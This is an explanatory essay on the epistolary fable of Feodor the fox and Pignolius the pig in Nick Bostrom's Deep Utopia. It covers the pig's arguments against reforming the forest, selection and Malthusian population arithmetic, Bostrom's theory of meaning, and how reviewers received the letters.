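# Pignolius the Pig and the Letters of Feodor the Fox in Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia

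## Who is Pignolius, and what happens in the fox's letters?

Pignolius is a pig in a long animal fable that runs through Nick Bostrom's philosophy book *Deep Utopia* (2024). The fable consists of letters from a young fox, Feodor, to his uncle. Feodor wants to make the forest a better place and seeks advice from Pignolius, who at first thinks the attempt is hopeless but later joins it.

### The book around the letters

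Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford until it closed in 2024. His earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014) dealt with what might go wrong if machines became more intelligent than people. In *Deep Utopia* he supposes that things go right, so that machines do all the work, technology has removed every practical problem, and people can reshape their bodies and minds at will. He calls this future a "solved world" and its inhabitants' condition "post-instrumental", meaning that nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. He wants to know what people would then live for. The Kirkus review of *Deep Utopia* quotes him describing this difficulty as "the problem we will face after we have solved all the other problems."

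Losing paid work is the smaller part of the problem, since people without jobs could still study, keep fit and raise children. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, picks out two of Bostrom's examples that threaten even these pursuits: tiny robots that exercise people's bodies while they sleep, and an AI that edits new skills directly into the brain. People who can get fit or learn a skill this way may wonder why anyone should make the effort.

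In Deep Utopia, an older, fictional version of Bostrom gives a course of lectures from Monday to Saturday, with handouts, assigned readings, questions from students and a blackout. Three friends, Tessius, Kelvin and Firafix, gatecrash the lectures and then discuss them and the readings at the public baths. At one point they discuss whether they are characters in a book. On Saturday a dean stops the last lecture before the speaker can disclose the meaning of life. According to steve.blog (2024), this interruption is on page 472.

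The fox's letters make up much of the reading that the lecturer assigns for the next session, as Brian Clegg notes in Popular Science Books' *Deep Utopia* (2024), so they appear in instalments, with philosophy and economics in between. The woodland stories take up roughly a quarter of the 525-page book, or about 130 pages, the length of a short novel. The Spectator Australia's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?* (2024) calls them an "epistolary novella". The other long story, "The Exaltation of ThermoRex", is about a portable room heater that inherits an industrialist's fortune and acquires a mind through the efforts of the foundation that spends the money.

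### The fox and his correspondence

Feodor addresses his letters to an Uncle Pasternaught. That name comes from the review by Calum Chace, who spells the fox's name "Feodore". Chace places the fox and the pig in a state of nature, before agriculture. Feodor nonetheless writes as a highly educated correspondent and understands enough scientific method to collect data and run experiments. Clegg calls the style "pseudo-ancient".

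Much of the comedy presumably comes from the mismatch between Feodor's scholarly prose and a society that has yet to plant a crop. The letters also show that he has good will, can reason, and knows how to test an idea, so a personal failing doesn't explain his difficulties. He lacks what a civilisation would have given him, such as stored food, tools, institutions, and the findings of earlier inquirers. The lectures, by contrast, begin with people who have all of these in unlimited supply and nothing left to do with them.

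In a December 2024 Goodreads review of *Deep Utopia*, Seth Benzell calls the hero the "EA-Fox". EA stands for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. The label fits the fox because he responds to distress by gathering data. Benzell ends his review by asking whether foxes actually eat carrots, which is a fair question because the fox is a predator who takes an interest in farming.

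Feodor writes the letters, so the reader knows Pignolius only through the account of a pupil who has gone looking for a teacher. We have only Feodor's word that the pig is wise and charming. Philosophical writers have long used this device, and it suits a character whose main role early in the story is to talk someone out of something.

### The visit to the mud bath

Readsome's *Deep Utopia*, a twelve-minute summary of the book, gives the most detailed account of the first meeting, though its wording may differ from Bostrom's. In this version, Feodor is so troubled by the suffering around him that he goes to Pignolius, a pig renowned for his wisdom, for a plan to put the world right. Pignolius, comfortable in his mud bath, declines to give him one. He argues that earlier generations would have fixed the world if anyone could, and that creatures who devote themselves to the general good lose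 out to those who attend to their own survival.

Pignolius has what a pig needs and is not looking for a cause. Nothing in the summary suggests that he is cruel or that he denies the suffering Feodor describes. He objects to the idea that someone ought to be able to do something about it. Because he is comfortable in his warm wallow, he has an interest in concluding that things should be left alone, which makes him a slightly less reliable judge. His conclusion could still be true, but Feodor has some reason to keep asking.

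The conversation does not end with Pignolius's refusal, and he and Feodor eventually agree to pool their resources and seek more knowledge. According to Readsome, the pig changes course because the two come to see the pursuit of truth as a "worthy perversion of nature". Pignolius thinks nature equips animals to survive and breed, so an animal that spends its days on inquiry is misusing that equipment. He appears to go ahead while still accepting that this is misuse.

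Pignolius agrees to look for more knowledge, but not that the world can be improved. Feodor came for a plan and leaves with a programme of research. Still, Pignolius would have had little reason to join if he were entirely sure of his case, since looking for more knowledge makes sense only if that knowledge might matter. By joining, he allows at least that his argument could be missing something. He also gives up the position he argued from, that of a contented animal who spends no effort on abstractions.

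### From inquiry to reform

The pig's role then changes. Chace describes him as Feodor's friend and mentor, and has the two of them "groping their way towards an agricultural revolution". Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, introduces a "charismatic pig" and his fox protégé who together decide to abolish all suffering in the forest, and if anything she puts the pig in the lead. By then Pignolius has gone from refusal to inquiry, and from inquiry to the kind of project he had told Feodor to forget. Neither reviewer explains this last change.

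The two reviewers also leave the order of the later episodes unclear. Farming would be a natural early step for anyone trying to end suffering among hungry animals, and a pair inclined to experiment could discover it by trial. But in the lectures, Bostrom suggests that storing food in granaries may have helped make early farmers' lives worse than those of the hunter-gatherers before them (pages 25 and 26, quoted at length by another Goodreads reviewer, Jacob Williams). An agricultural revolution in the forest might therefore improve the animals' techniques without improving the lives of those who live through it.

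The aim that Davis reports is also far larger than the one Feodor brought to the mud bath. Partial progress can satisfy a fox who wants the world to be better, but abolishing all suffering would include ending what the forest animals do to one another. In a footnote quoted by another Goodreads reviewer, Bostrom imagines visitors from an advanced civilisation who insist on preserving Earth's "predator populations", by which they mean its human killers and death squads, and he calls such an attitude "appallingly callous". He directs the comparison at people who would keep wild nature exactly as it is. This makes a fox an interesting choice of reformer, since a thorough campaign against suffering would have to address the suffering that foxes cause.

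### The accomplice and the end of the project

By the time of the campaign, the fox and the pig have helpers. According to Davis, one of them decides that it is his moral duty "to impregnate as many fertile females as possible". She doesn't give his name, species or reasoning, but he may be drawing on an idea in the pig's first speech. If animals who care about the general good leave too few descendants, one of them can try to help by leaving a great many. The joke is presumably that his moral duty would, for once, conveniently match his ordinary drive to reproduce.

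Davis summarizes the episode and the scheme's outcome in a single sentence, saying that the friends fail but the accomplice arrives at his duty. The plan therefore wins at least one convert, who has found a form of altruism that requires very little sacrifice.

On Goodreads, benny b. (May 2025) also reports that the project fails, and says the fox and the pig are trying to "thwart malthus and establish utopia". Thomas Malthus was the English economist who argued that population tends to grow until it consumes any surplus. Davis's version, in which the enemy is suffering, is compatible with this one if much of the forest's misery comes from having more animals than the forest can comfortably feed. In that case the accomplice's contribution made the problem worse, because every additional litter would need food.

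## Is Pignolius right that the world cannot be improved?

Pignolius has two reasons for leaving the world alone. One is that nobody has fixed it so far, which is weak evidence that nobody can. The other is that natural selection works against reformers, which is a real obstacle, though animals can get around it under some conditions. Bostrom's lecture on population raises a further problem, which is that a reform can work exactly as intended and still leave the average animal worse off.

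### The pig's two arguments

Readsome reports only the first premise of the short argument from history, but the next step is easy to infer because the forest is clearly still full of suffering.

1. If anyone could fix the world, one of the countless earlier generations would have done so.
2. No earlier generation has done so.
3. Therefore nobody can fix the world.

The selection argument is about the animals who would improve the world. In Readsome's version, the pig concludes from the disadvantages of abstract goodness that trying to improve the world is a "self-correcting error". To reach that conclusion, he needs premise 3 below, which is about inheritance.

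1. Animals who work for the general good use up energy that they could have spent on surviving and breeding.
2. They therefore leave fewer descendants than animals who look after themselves.
3. Young animals tend to inherit their parents' dispositions.
4. Therefore the wish to improve the world becomes rarer until it dies out.

Even if this argument is sound, it shows only that few animals will try to improve the world, and a few may be enough. Somebody only has to invent the granary once, and after that selfish animals will copy it for their own benefit.

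The two arguments also weaken each other. If reformers have always been rare, then few animals have ever tried to fix the world, and their failure is weaker evidence that it can't be fixed. Suppose Feodor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the world is fixable. If each generation in a fixable world had a 1 in 100 chance of finding the solution, a thousand failures in a row should lower his estimate to about 1 in 23,000. If the chance was only 1 in 100,000, because hardly anyone was looking, the same thousand failures should lower his estimate only to 49.75%. The pig can reply that "countless" generations means far more than a thousand, but that helps him only if Feodor's own chances are no better than theirs were.

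### Why has nobody fixed the forest already?

Bostrom dealt with a similar puzzle about the human body long before he wrote the fable. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) considered drugs and other interventions that might improve healthy people, for example by strengthening memory. They proposed that anyone who recommends such a change should first answer the "evolutionary optimality challenge": if the change would be an improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?"

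They take the challenge seriously because it is easy to damage a complicated system that nobody fully understands. They cite a claim that medicine did more harm than good until about 1900, and estimates that medical treatment causes 2 to 4 percent of deaths in the United States. Doctors make mistakes on this scale even with large clinical trials, so a fox and a pig with a plan for the whole forest should be careful too.

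Bostrom and Sandberg nonetheless accept three kinds of answer. They were writing about bodies, not societies, so applying their test to the forest is an interpretation of the fable rather than Bostrom's own commentary on it. *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques* provides some precedent for extending the test, since it applies it to methods of thinking.

One good answer is that conditions have changed. The human brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, so a more active brain would have been dangerous when food was scarce. People with plenty to eat can supply the extra energy. Likewise, animals with barely enough to eat can't spare much time for experiments or much food for strangers, but with a surplus they could. Feodor can't give this answer when he first visits the pig, because he presumably lives in much the same forest as his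 grandparents did. He could give it later, if farming produced a surplus.

Another reply is that natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which is not what the reformer wants. Bostrom and Sandberg compare the would-be improver to a mediocre technician who could never design a BMW but could turn one into a crude device for collecting rainwater. Fear and hunger pangs may help forest animals survive and breed, in which case selection will preserve them however unpleasant they are. Feodor wants less suffering, so the long survival of suffering is no sign that he is attempting something impossible. This works well against anyone who thinks nature knows best, but less well against Pignolius, because he talks about earlier generations of animals, who presumably disliked suffering as much as Feodor does.

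The remaining answer is that evolution lacked the tools. It can alter instincts over many generations, but it can't negotiate a truce or write down the results of an experiment. Feodor can do both, and if earlier animals couldn't, the lack of these abilities explains their failure as well as evolution's. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution, because evolution has often done with primitive means what engineers still can't do with modern ones. Feodor's method may be new, but he has little equipment, and he would have to show in each case what the method makes possible.

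The test therefore applies to one proposal at a time. Pignolius rejects all proposals together, but a single one with a good answer would show that somebody can improve the world, even if nobody can fix it completely.

### Would reformers die out?

An invented example shows how powerful the selection argument can be. Suppose that half the animals in the forest are reformers, that the young always take after their parents, and that reformers leave 5% fewer offspring than the others. The ratio of reformers to others starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.95 in each generation. After *t* generations the reformers' share is

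0.95^*t* / (1 + 0.95^*t*).

This comes to 37% after 10 generations, about 7% after 50 and 0.6% after 100. A smaller sacrifice only delays the decline. With a sacrifice of 1%, reaching 0.6% takes about 510 generations.

Even a successful reform doesn't stop reformers from declining relative to selfish animals if it benefits every animal equally. If the reformers' work allows every animal to raise a fifth more young, selfish animals gain as much as reformers do, and the ratio of reformers to selfish animals falls just as fast as it would have without the reform.

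The decline stops if the benefits go mainly to animals that share the reformer's inherited disposition. Relatives are the best-known case, because they are likely to share it. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours a sacrifice when the number of extra offspring the relative has, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, is greater than the number the reformer gives up. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so selection favours a reformer giving up 5% of its offspring if this raises a sibling's by more than 10%.

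Reformers who aren't related can get a similar result by helping one another. If mutual aid raises the number of their offspring by 8%, it more than makes up for the 5% they lose by being reformers, and their share grows from half to 78% in 50 generations. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) observes that evolution often rewards cooperation, and suggests that sexual selection might even favour great benevolence. But the reformers have to recognise one another and exclude animals who accept help without giving any, which may be hard for a fox who wants to help the whole forest.

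Ideals can also spread by teaching. Suppose that in every generation the reformers win over 1% of the other animals' young. Their share then levels off at 20% instead of falling to zero, and if they win over 2.5% it stays at half. In this example the final share is the rate of conversion divided by the reformers' 5% reproductive disadvantage. This assumes that nobody converts the reformers' own young to selfishness, but the reformers need to persuade only a few of the others. Pignolius's own change of mind is evidence that persuasion can work in the forest, and it didn't require him or Feodor to have descendants.

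Finally, a rule can require all the animals to contribute the same 5%, so that reformers no longer leave fewer young than their neighbours. But somebody must enforce the rule, and enforcement is also work for the general good, so the rule has to make everyone share that work too.

The problem with the accomplice's breeding plan, which looks like a more direct solution, is that his descendants will probably inherit his enthusiasm for mating more reliably than his concern for the forest. Those who inherit only the enthusiasm will multiply faster because they give up nothing to be good.

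In *The Future of Human Evolution*, which is not about the fable, Bostrom (2004) observes that a man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks, but few men do because few have a strong desire for reproductive success in the abstract. He thinks people would probably evolve preferences closer to that desire if technology and society stayed as they are. Selection would thus favour the accomplice's goal whether or not anyone cared about the forest, so his plan is better read as a parody of an answer than as a serious one.

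There is also a problem with calling reform an "error", even where the pig's arithmetic holds. Bostrom imagines a plague that kills all mammals, and remarks that the pathogens' victory would show they were fitter but would not be a good thing. In the same way, selfish animals could inherit the forest without that being a good outcome.

### How peace can make the average life worse

Bostrom's lecture builds on Malthus's idea that population growth consumes any surplus. In this "Malthusian trap," the average life keeps returning to bare survival. According to Readsome, even peace and better food storage can make the average life worse. A little arithmetic shows how this happens.

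In a hypothetical forest of 1,000 animals, 50 are born each year. Violence kills 20 a year, and hunger and disease kill 30, so the population is steady. Then the animals make peace. The next year there are 50 births and only 30 deaths, so the population grows by 2%. At that rate it would double in 35 years, but the forest doesn't produce twice as much food. Each animal's share shrinks, hunger and disease kill more of them, and growth stops only when hunger and disease kill 5% of the animals each year.

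The average lifespan ends up the same as before. In a steady population with 5 births per 100 animals a year, the average animal lives for 100 divided by 5, or 20 years, whatever kills it. But those years are worse, because for hunger and disease to kill 5 in 100 instead of 3, the surviving animals must also be hungrier and sicker. The violence had kept the population small enough for the survivors to eat fairly well.

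Food storage has the same effect where famine limits the population. A famine that kills a fifth of the animals every tenth winter removes roughly 2 in 100 a year on average, and leaves more food for the rest in the years between. Granaries prevent the famine, so the population grows until the animals are always a little hungry.

The outcome depends heavily on births, as the following steady states show. All figures except lifespans are per 100 animals per year.

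| Forest | Births | Deaths from violence | Deaths from hunger and disease | Average lifespan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the peace | 5 | 2 | 3 | 20 years |
| Peace, same births | 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 years |
| Peace, more births | 6 | 0 | 6 | about 17 years |
| Peace, fewer births | 2 | 0 | 2 | 50 years |

The example is simplified. Hungry mothers may bear fewer young, and if births fell to 4 per 100, then 4 per 100 would die of hunger and disease, which is fewer than 5 but still more than the 3 who died that way before the peace. The animals would also enjoy some good years before the population caught up, and those years have some value. The peaceful forest contains more animals, so someone who cares about total happiness and thinks that even the hungrier lives are worth living might still prefer it.

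According to benny b.'s account of the project, Bostrom himself linked the fable to Malthus. Most of what the fox and the pig might do for the forest would leave them in the second row of the table. Stopping predators, curing diseases and storing food all prevent deaths, and farming adds food, but none of these improves the final state unless births fall or the food supply keeps growing faster than the population. If the accomplice has his way, they end up in the third row.

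Population growth gives Pignolius a better argument than either of his own. Earlier generations may have improved the forest many times, but population growth canceled each improvement and left nothing for Feodor to see. But this also suggests that the improvements didn't last because those generations had no way to limit births.

The trap doesn't always operate, either. Human living standards have risen for about two hundred years because the economy has grown faster than the population. In the 2004 paper, Bostrom attributes this to people reproducing slowly and often wanting fewer children than they could support. He doesn't expect it to last forever, since either evolution or technology could remove these restraints.

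### Coordination as the way out

The technology that worries Bostrom most in that paper is uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer. Uploads could duplicate themselves almost instantly, and their population might double in days or less. No economy could grow that fast, so without limits on copying, average income would fall until frequent reproduction became impossible. Competition might also favour uploads who gave up art, friendship and play for constant work. Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they remain conscious and still enjoy such things. They are in the same position as the reformers in the forest, because they spend resources on something other than multiplying.

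He considers two remedies. The first is to stop ruthless competitors from arising at all. He rejects this because some people alive today would already copy themselves as often as they could, and because complete prevention might require a society in which nothing ever changed. He prefers the second, which is to change the conditions of success, for example with taxes and subsidies, so that eudaemonic agents reproduce at least as well as their rivals. In the forest example, extra food that let reformers raise about 5% more young would be enough.

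Bostrom thinks that good intentions and free markets probably wouldn't produce this result by themselves. Powerful competitors might steal from the eudaemonic agents, and the agents' values might change over the generations. Even if everyone wants such agents to survive, each person may leave it to others to help them, because one person's contribution makes almost no difference.

The policy also has to apply everywhere. If the animals in one valley limit births and support their reformers while those in the next valley breed and work as hard as they can, the next valley's animals will eventually take over. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or a moral code that nearly everyone shares and that includes means for its own enforcement.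 Of these, the moral code would suit a forest without a state. Bostrom also warns, in *What is a Singleton?*, that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral", so the animals would still have to worry about who was in charge.

The same idea recurs in *Deep Utopia*. Smith reports in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* that Bostrom argues population control has to cross national borders because land is finite. Bostrom adds that some of the necessary steps may have to come before technology "pulls the knots so tight that no fingers can untie them."

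A single world order may not be the only option. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that competition can push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Three things could in principle prevent this: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defenders. With a strong enough defence, the valley that limits its births could hold out against its more numerous neighbours. Assadi's example of a change that nobody chose is the rise of agriculture, which is a problem for Feodor and Pignolius because they may think of farming as their own reform. Once some animals farm, the others may have to join them or lose out, whether or not farming makes anyone happier.

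Peter McCluskey (2024), in his *Book review* of Deep Utopia, complains that Bostrom raises Malthus but offers "too little analysis" for readers to guess whether there is a good answer. He asks sarcastically whether we should wait for the next book, or perhaps cooperate. He objects that Bostrom leaves readers unsure how uncomfortable the trade-offs would be, though he doesn't regard Malthus as a strong argument against utopia. The 2004 paper partly fills this gap by explaining why cooperation would have to be universal and what it might consist of, but it doesn't estimate how much it would demand. In the table, the forest with a 50-year lifespan has 60% fewer births per head than the original, and somebody would have to persuade or force the animals to accept that.

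Schwitzgebel doubts that such an arrangement would last. Evolution needs only heritable traits and differences in reproductive rate, and he thinks most technological utopias would have both. Even if our descendants could use 99.99% of the energy in a region expanding at 99.99% of the speed of light, their resources would be finite. He guesses that futures without reproductive competition are unstable, because a single lineage that multiplies exponentially is enough to restart it.

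Bostrom largely agrees with Pignolius about what happens by default, so they differ mainly over whether any authority could keep stopping lineages that outgrow the rest. That depends partly on how fast those lineages grow. In a forest of a million animals whose numbers are otherwise steady, the descendants of one animal, increasing by 2% a year, would need about 700 years to equal all the rest. An upload whose copies doubled in number every day would reach a million in about 20 days.

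## What does the fable say about meaning, and how have readers taken it?

Feodor has a purpose because so much is wrong with the forest. The people in Bostrom's lectures have trouble finding one because nobody needs their help. Feodor's life can be meaningful on Bostrom's account of meaning, even though his project fails. It is much less meaningful on the rival account by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, which Bostrom also discusses. Reviewers have mostly judged the letters as entertainment, and many found them dull or couldn't see what they had to do with the lectures.

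### Too many problems or none

In *The path to utopia*, a 2024 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Bostrom compares the human soul to an insect held in shape by its exoskeleton. The exoskeleton stands for practical necessities, such as earning the rent and brushing one's teeth, and he wonders what would happen to the soul without them. The forest animals in the fable face many such necessities, since hunger and predators largely determine how they spend their days.

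Bostrom also discusses "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors, keeping up a tradition or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He thinks urgent needs hide these values, as the sun hides the stars, and that they would come into view in a solved world. Feodor could hardly justify spending an afternoon on the shape of his life while his neighbours starve. But even he has some time for quiet values, since he keeps up an elegant correspondence with his uncle that doesn't help feed anyone.

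The letters also deal with suffering, which the lectures mostly leave out. Daniel Hageman, a Goodreads reviewer, quotes a passage from Friday's lecture in which the lecturer explains that he says little about suffering because his theme is utopia. The lecturer adds that reducing suffering, especially when it is extreme, may matter more than anything else in decisions about the future. A student who has just heard a lecture on whether immortals would get bored therefore goes home to read about animals who would welcome a much longer life.

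This contrast makes it harder to envy Feodor. He has a purpose only because other animals are miserable, and he would lose that purpose if he got his wish. Anyone who wanted to preserve problems to give people something to do would have to justify this to the animals suffering from them. In the interview, Bostrom says that getting rid of the bad things in human and animal life might be reason enough to want utopia, even without considering the good things it would contain.

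### Does Feodor's quest meet Bostrom's conditions?

Bostrom calls his theory "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". According to the definition that another Goodreads reviewer copied out, a purpose is the meaning of someone's life if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. The purpose is encompassing for that person, which means roughly that it fills the person's life.
2. The person has strong reason to embrace it.
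3. This reason comes from outside the person's "mundane", or everyday, existence.

Bostrom states the theory for people in general, so applying it to a fox is a matter of interpretation.

The quest is encompassing, at least while it lasts. Bostrom writes on page 325, as quoted on steve.blog, that many people have goals but "relatively few have missions." Feodor has a mission, and he keeps to it even after Pignolius turns him down. He presumably still spends many hours finding food, but a purpose can organise a life without taking up most of the day.

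It is less obvious whether Feodor has strong reason to embrace the quest. The suffering around him is a reason to help, but how strong a reason depends on whether help could work. If Pignolius were certainly right that nobody can improve the world, Feodor would have reason to wish it were better, but not much reason to spend his life trying to improve it. However, the pig's arguments leave some chance of success, and a small chance of helping thousands of animals can justify a large sacrifice by one fox. The research programme is easier to defend than the later campaign, because an animal who doesn't know whether a problem has a solution should usually find out first.

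The plan's failure complicates this, since a fox who knew everything would have foreseen it and had no reason to adopt the plan. But people usually judge a decision by what the decider could have known. A doctor has good reason to try a promising treatment even if the patient dies. If Bostrom's "strong reason" works in the same way, Feodor meets this condition too.

The requirement that the reason come from outside everyday existence is the hardest to apply. If a fox's everyday existence consists of his own meals, den and mates, the suffering of strangers lies outside it, and Feodor meets the requirement. If it includes the whole ordinary life of the forest, hunger is part of it, and he would need a reason from further away, such as a god's command or a moral truth that holds whether or not any animal cares about it. The description of inquiry as a "worthy perversion of nature" suggests a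 reason of this kind, because whatever makes the perversion worthy must come from outside nature.

The accomplice who takes up breeding as a moral duty shows why the theory requires more than commitment. His purpose could easily occupy his whole life, and he justifies it by something beyond his own appetites. But if more litters mean more hungry animals, he doesn't have strong reason to embrace that purpose, however sincere he is.

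Pignolius fails for a different reason while he is in his mud bath. Wallowing may fill his days, and he has good reason to enjoy it, but that reason is his own comfort, an everyday one. His reputation for wisdom doesn't help. Bostrom laments on page 259, in a passage steve.blog also quotes, that wisdom often comes so late that "the only fruit that grows on the tree of experience is resignation." This describes the pig quite well at the first meeting. He gains a purpose of the right kind only when he joins the fox.

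People in a solved world might meet the conditions without anyone having to suffer. In *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports Bostrom's suggestion that religious rituals would remain, because people can't send a robot to fast for them on Yom Kippur. Similarly, a grandmother may have wanted her descendants to remember her, and only they can do it. These duties come from outside daily life and don't depend on anything being wrong with the world. They may still seem slight next to Feodor's. Alexander also doubts that religion would keep its hold if superintelligent people worked out which religion, if any, was true.

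### Can a failed quest give a life meaning?

Bostrom's conditions for meaning don't require success. A purpose can fill someone's life, and they can have excellent reasons for it, even if they never achieve it. On this theory, the failure at the end of the letters doesn't take away the meaning Feodor's life had while he was trying, though he may need another purpose afterwards.

Metz's theory is more demanding. As Hammerton describes Bostrom's use of it, a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. People in a solved world can't meet this standard, because machines produce everything of value without them. Feodor has trouble meeting it even though the forest badly needs his help, because his help doesn't work.

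Feodor may have produced some value on the way, since his research could have taught the animals something and a few of them may have eaten better for a while. But he aimed at far more than this, and most of the meaning he hoped for would have come from achieving it. Metz's standard, as Bostrom uses it, also makes meaning depend partly on luck. Two foxes could make the same plan and work equally hard, and one could succeed because of a run of mild winters. The lucky fox would have the more meaningful life. Some people will accept this, since we tend to think that a scientist who finds a cure has achieved something that an equally devoted colleague has not, but it seems harsher to say that the colleague's whole life was less meaningful.

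Bostrom replies that people could orient themselves towards the good simply by being virtuous and by loving and appreciating the good around them. Hammerton reports that Bostrom thinks a solved world would offer better opportunities for this than ours, and asks why it shouldn't be enough. By the same reasoning, the forest offers worse opportunities because it contains less good to appreciate, so the reply applies better to the people in the lectures than to the fox.

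Bostrom's reply doesn't exclude Feodor, though. Anyone who loves the good will mind when it is missing, and Feodor's distress at the suffering around him is evidence that he loves it. In the forest, an animal who claimed to love the good but never tried to help would be hard to believe. In a solved world nobody needs help, so appreciation may be all that such love requires. If so, Bostrom excuses people from effort only where it would be useless.

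Pignolius appreciates warm mud, which is good for a pig, but he has heard about the suffering outside and has sent Feodor away without a plan. If he enjoyed the same mud in a solved world, there would be nothing to reproach him for. Bostrom defends such pleasures. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he suggests that a person's 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on a 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one drunk a century earlier. He also told Clearer Thinking that plain pleasure "might ultimately be the most important single thing" in utopia, though he would add other things.

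The two theories give different answers about whether Pignolius was right to get out of the mud. On Bostrom's theory, he gained a meaningful purpose. On the theory that a life needs to produce value, he gave up his comfort for a project that produced little, and his original advice to leave things alone looks prudent. Even on Bostrom's theory, it isn't clear that he was better off. Hammerton complains that Bostrom suggests rich experiences could make up for a lack of meaning in utopia but doesn't explain how to weigh the two. Pignolius instead gave up comfort for meaning, and we can't say whether that was a good trade without a way to weigh them.

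### Why Bostrom chose this form

Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that the book was "designed to be an experience" that would put readers in a position to think for themselves, rather than to present a thesis and argue for it. He hopes that if people in an AI lab or a government ever have to decide what future they want, they will read it first and approach the decision with curiosity, generosity and some playfulness. In Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia*, he says that he used humour to make hard material accessible but "didn't dumb anything down."

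He was talking about the whole book, but his remarks also fit the letters. Feodor already has much of the attitude Bostrom wants to encourage, yet he still fails. A reader could conclude that people planning the future will need more than the right attitude. The interviewer, Rhett Morgan, also thinks the nested structure lets Bostrom keep some distance from his ideas and attack them from several sides. For example, a pig can argue for doing nothing without the lecturer endorsing it.

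### What readers made of the letters

The most common complaint is that the letters are boring. Brian Clegg of Popular Science Books calls them "deeply tedious" and had to skip much of them to avoid falling asleep. A post on steve.blog calls the animal episodes "pure filler" that runs for 20 to 40 pages at a time, and recommends skipping them. These reactions are better evidence that the letters bore some readers than that they have no point, because a reader who skips much of a story is poorly placed to judge its purpose.

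Alexander's reading is better evidence on that question, because he looked hard for hidden meanings in the book. He half expected it to end by revealing that the woodland animals had created the lectures as a simulation. Even so, he could draw only "the vaguest of connections" between the letters and the main text. He estimates that the letters take up about 50 pages, far less than the quarter of the book that another reader's estimate implies.

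Part of the trouble may be that the fable's clearest connection to the rest of the book is through Malthus, whom some readers regard as a side issue. A Goodreads reviewer named James says that Malthusian outcomes are "not a part of the main project of the book", and he got little out of the parables. steve.blog advises skipping the first 118 pages, partly to avoid Malthus. Readers who followed this and its advice about the fable would miss both the population argument and the story in which two animals face the problem it describes.

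The warmest response comes from benny b. on Goodreads, who did connect the fable with Malthus. This reader found it "dripping with symbolism", admitted that almost all of it "escapes me", and loved the whole layered book, comparing it to *The Pale King*, David Foster Wallace's unfinished novel. The reader seems to have enjoyed sensing that there was more to find. Clegg also sensed something deep that he could never quite extract, but he enjoyed it less.

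Other critics liked the parts better than the combination. The reviewer in The Spectator Australia calls the letters "Watership Down with bonus existentialism", after Richard Adams's novel about rabbits, and guesses that Bostrom included them to give readers a break between heavier sections. This reviewer can't fault any single part but thinks they don't fit together, and would have split the book into at least two. Hammerton mostly enjoyed the playfulness, and calls the form "a worthwhile but not wholly successful experiment." Clegg calls the book a "magnificent failure" but is glad to have read it. Even Alexander thinks the fiction was a good decision, because it gives people a rest from a long work of philosophy.

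The book has done better than the comments on the letters might suggest. About 58% of the 810 ratings on its Goodreads page give it four or five stars. Bostrom's page for the book lists a PenCraft award in the category "Fiction: Intrigue", an unusual award for a work of philosophy. Metz, whose theory Bostrom questions, calls the book "Brilliant!" in a quote on the same page, though authors choose which praise to display.

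Several readers preferred the story of ThermoRex, the room heater that inherits a fortune. The Spectator Australia called it "by far the most polished and entertaining digression", and a Goodreads reviewer who disliked nearly everything else thought it the book's only redeeming feature. Alexander attributes this to a question that a character asks near the end: should the trustees have agreed if the heater, once it could express a wish, had asked to go back to being a heater? Readers may not know the answer, but they know what Bostrom wants them to think about, whereas in the letters they have to find the question themselves.

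*The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2002) is a much plainer fable. In it, a kingdom feeds its people to a dragon, which represents ageing. After the dragon dies, Bostrom adds a section headed "Moral" with eight numbered lessons, one of which warns against assuming that something is impossible because every past attempt has failed. Pignolius makes nearly the same assumption, but he is wise and likeable, and the reformers in his story do fail, so readers must decide for themselves whether he is mistaken.

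Alexander's main objection is that Bostrom didn't write a story set in a deep utopia. He thinks the book was "crying out" for one, to test whether anyone could describe people there whose lives we would recognise as happy and meaningful, though he isn't sure he could write it himself. Bostrom has a partial answer, since he told Kirkus Reviews that the three friends, with their days of lectures and conversation, are "a fragment of utopia." Feodor and Pignolius also spend their time thinking in good company, but they need an answer because their neighbours are hungry.
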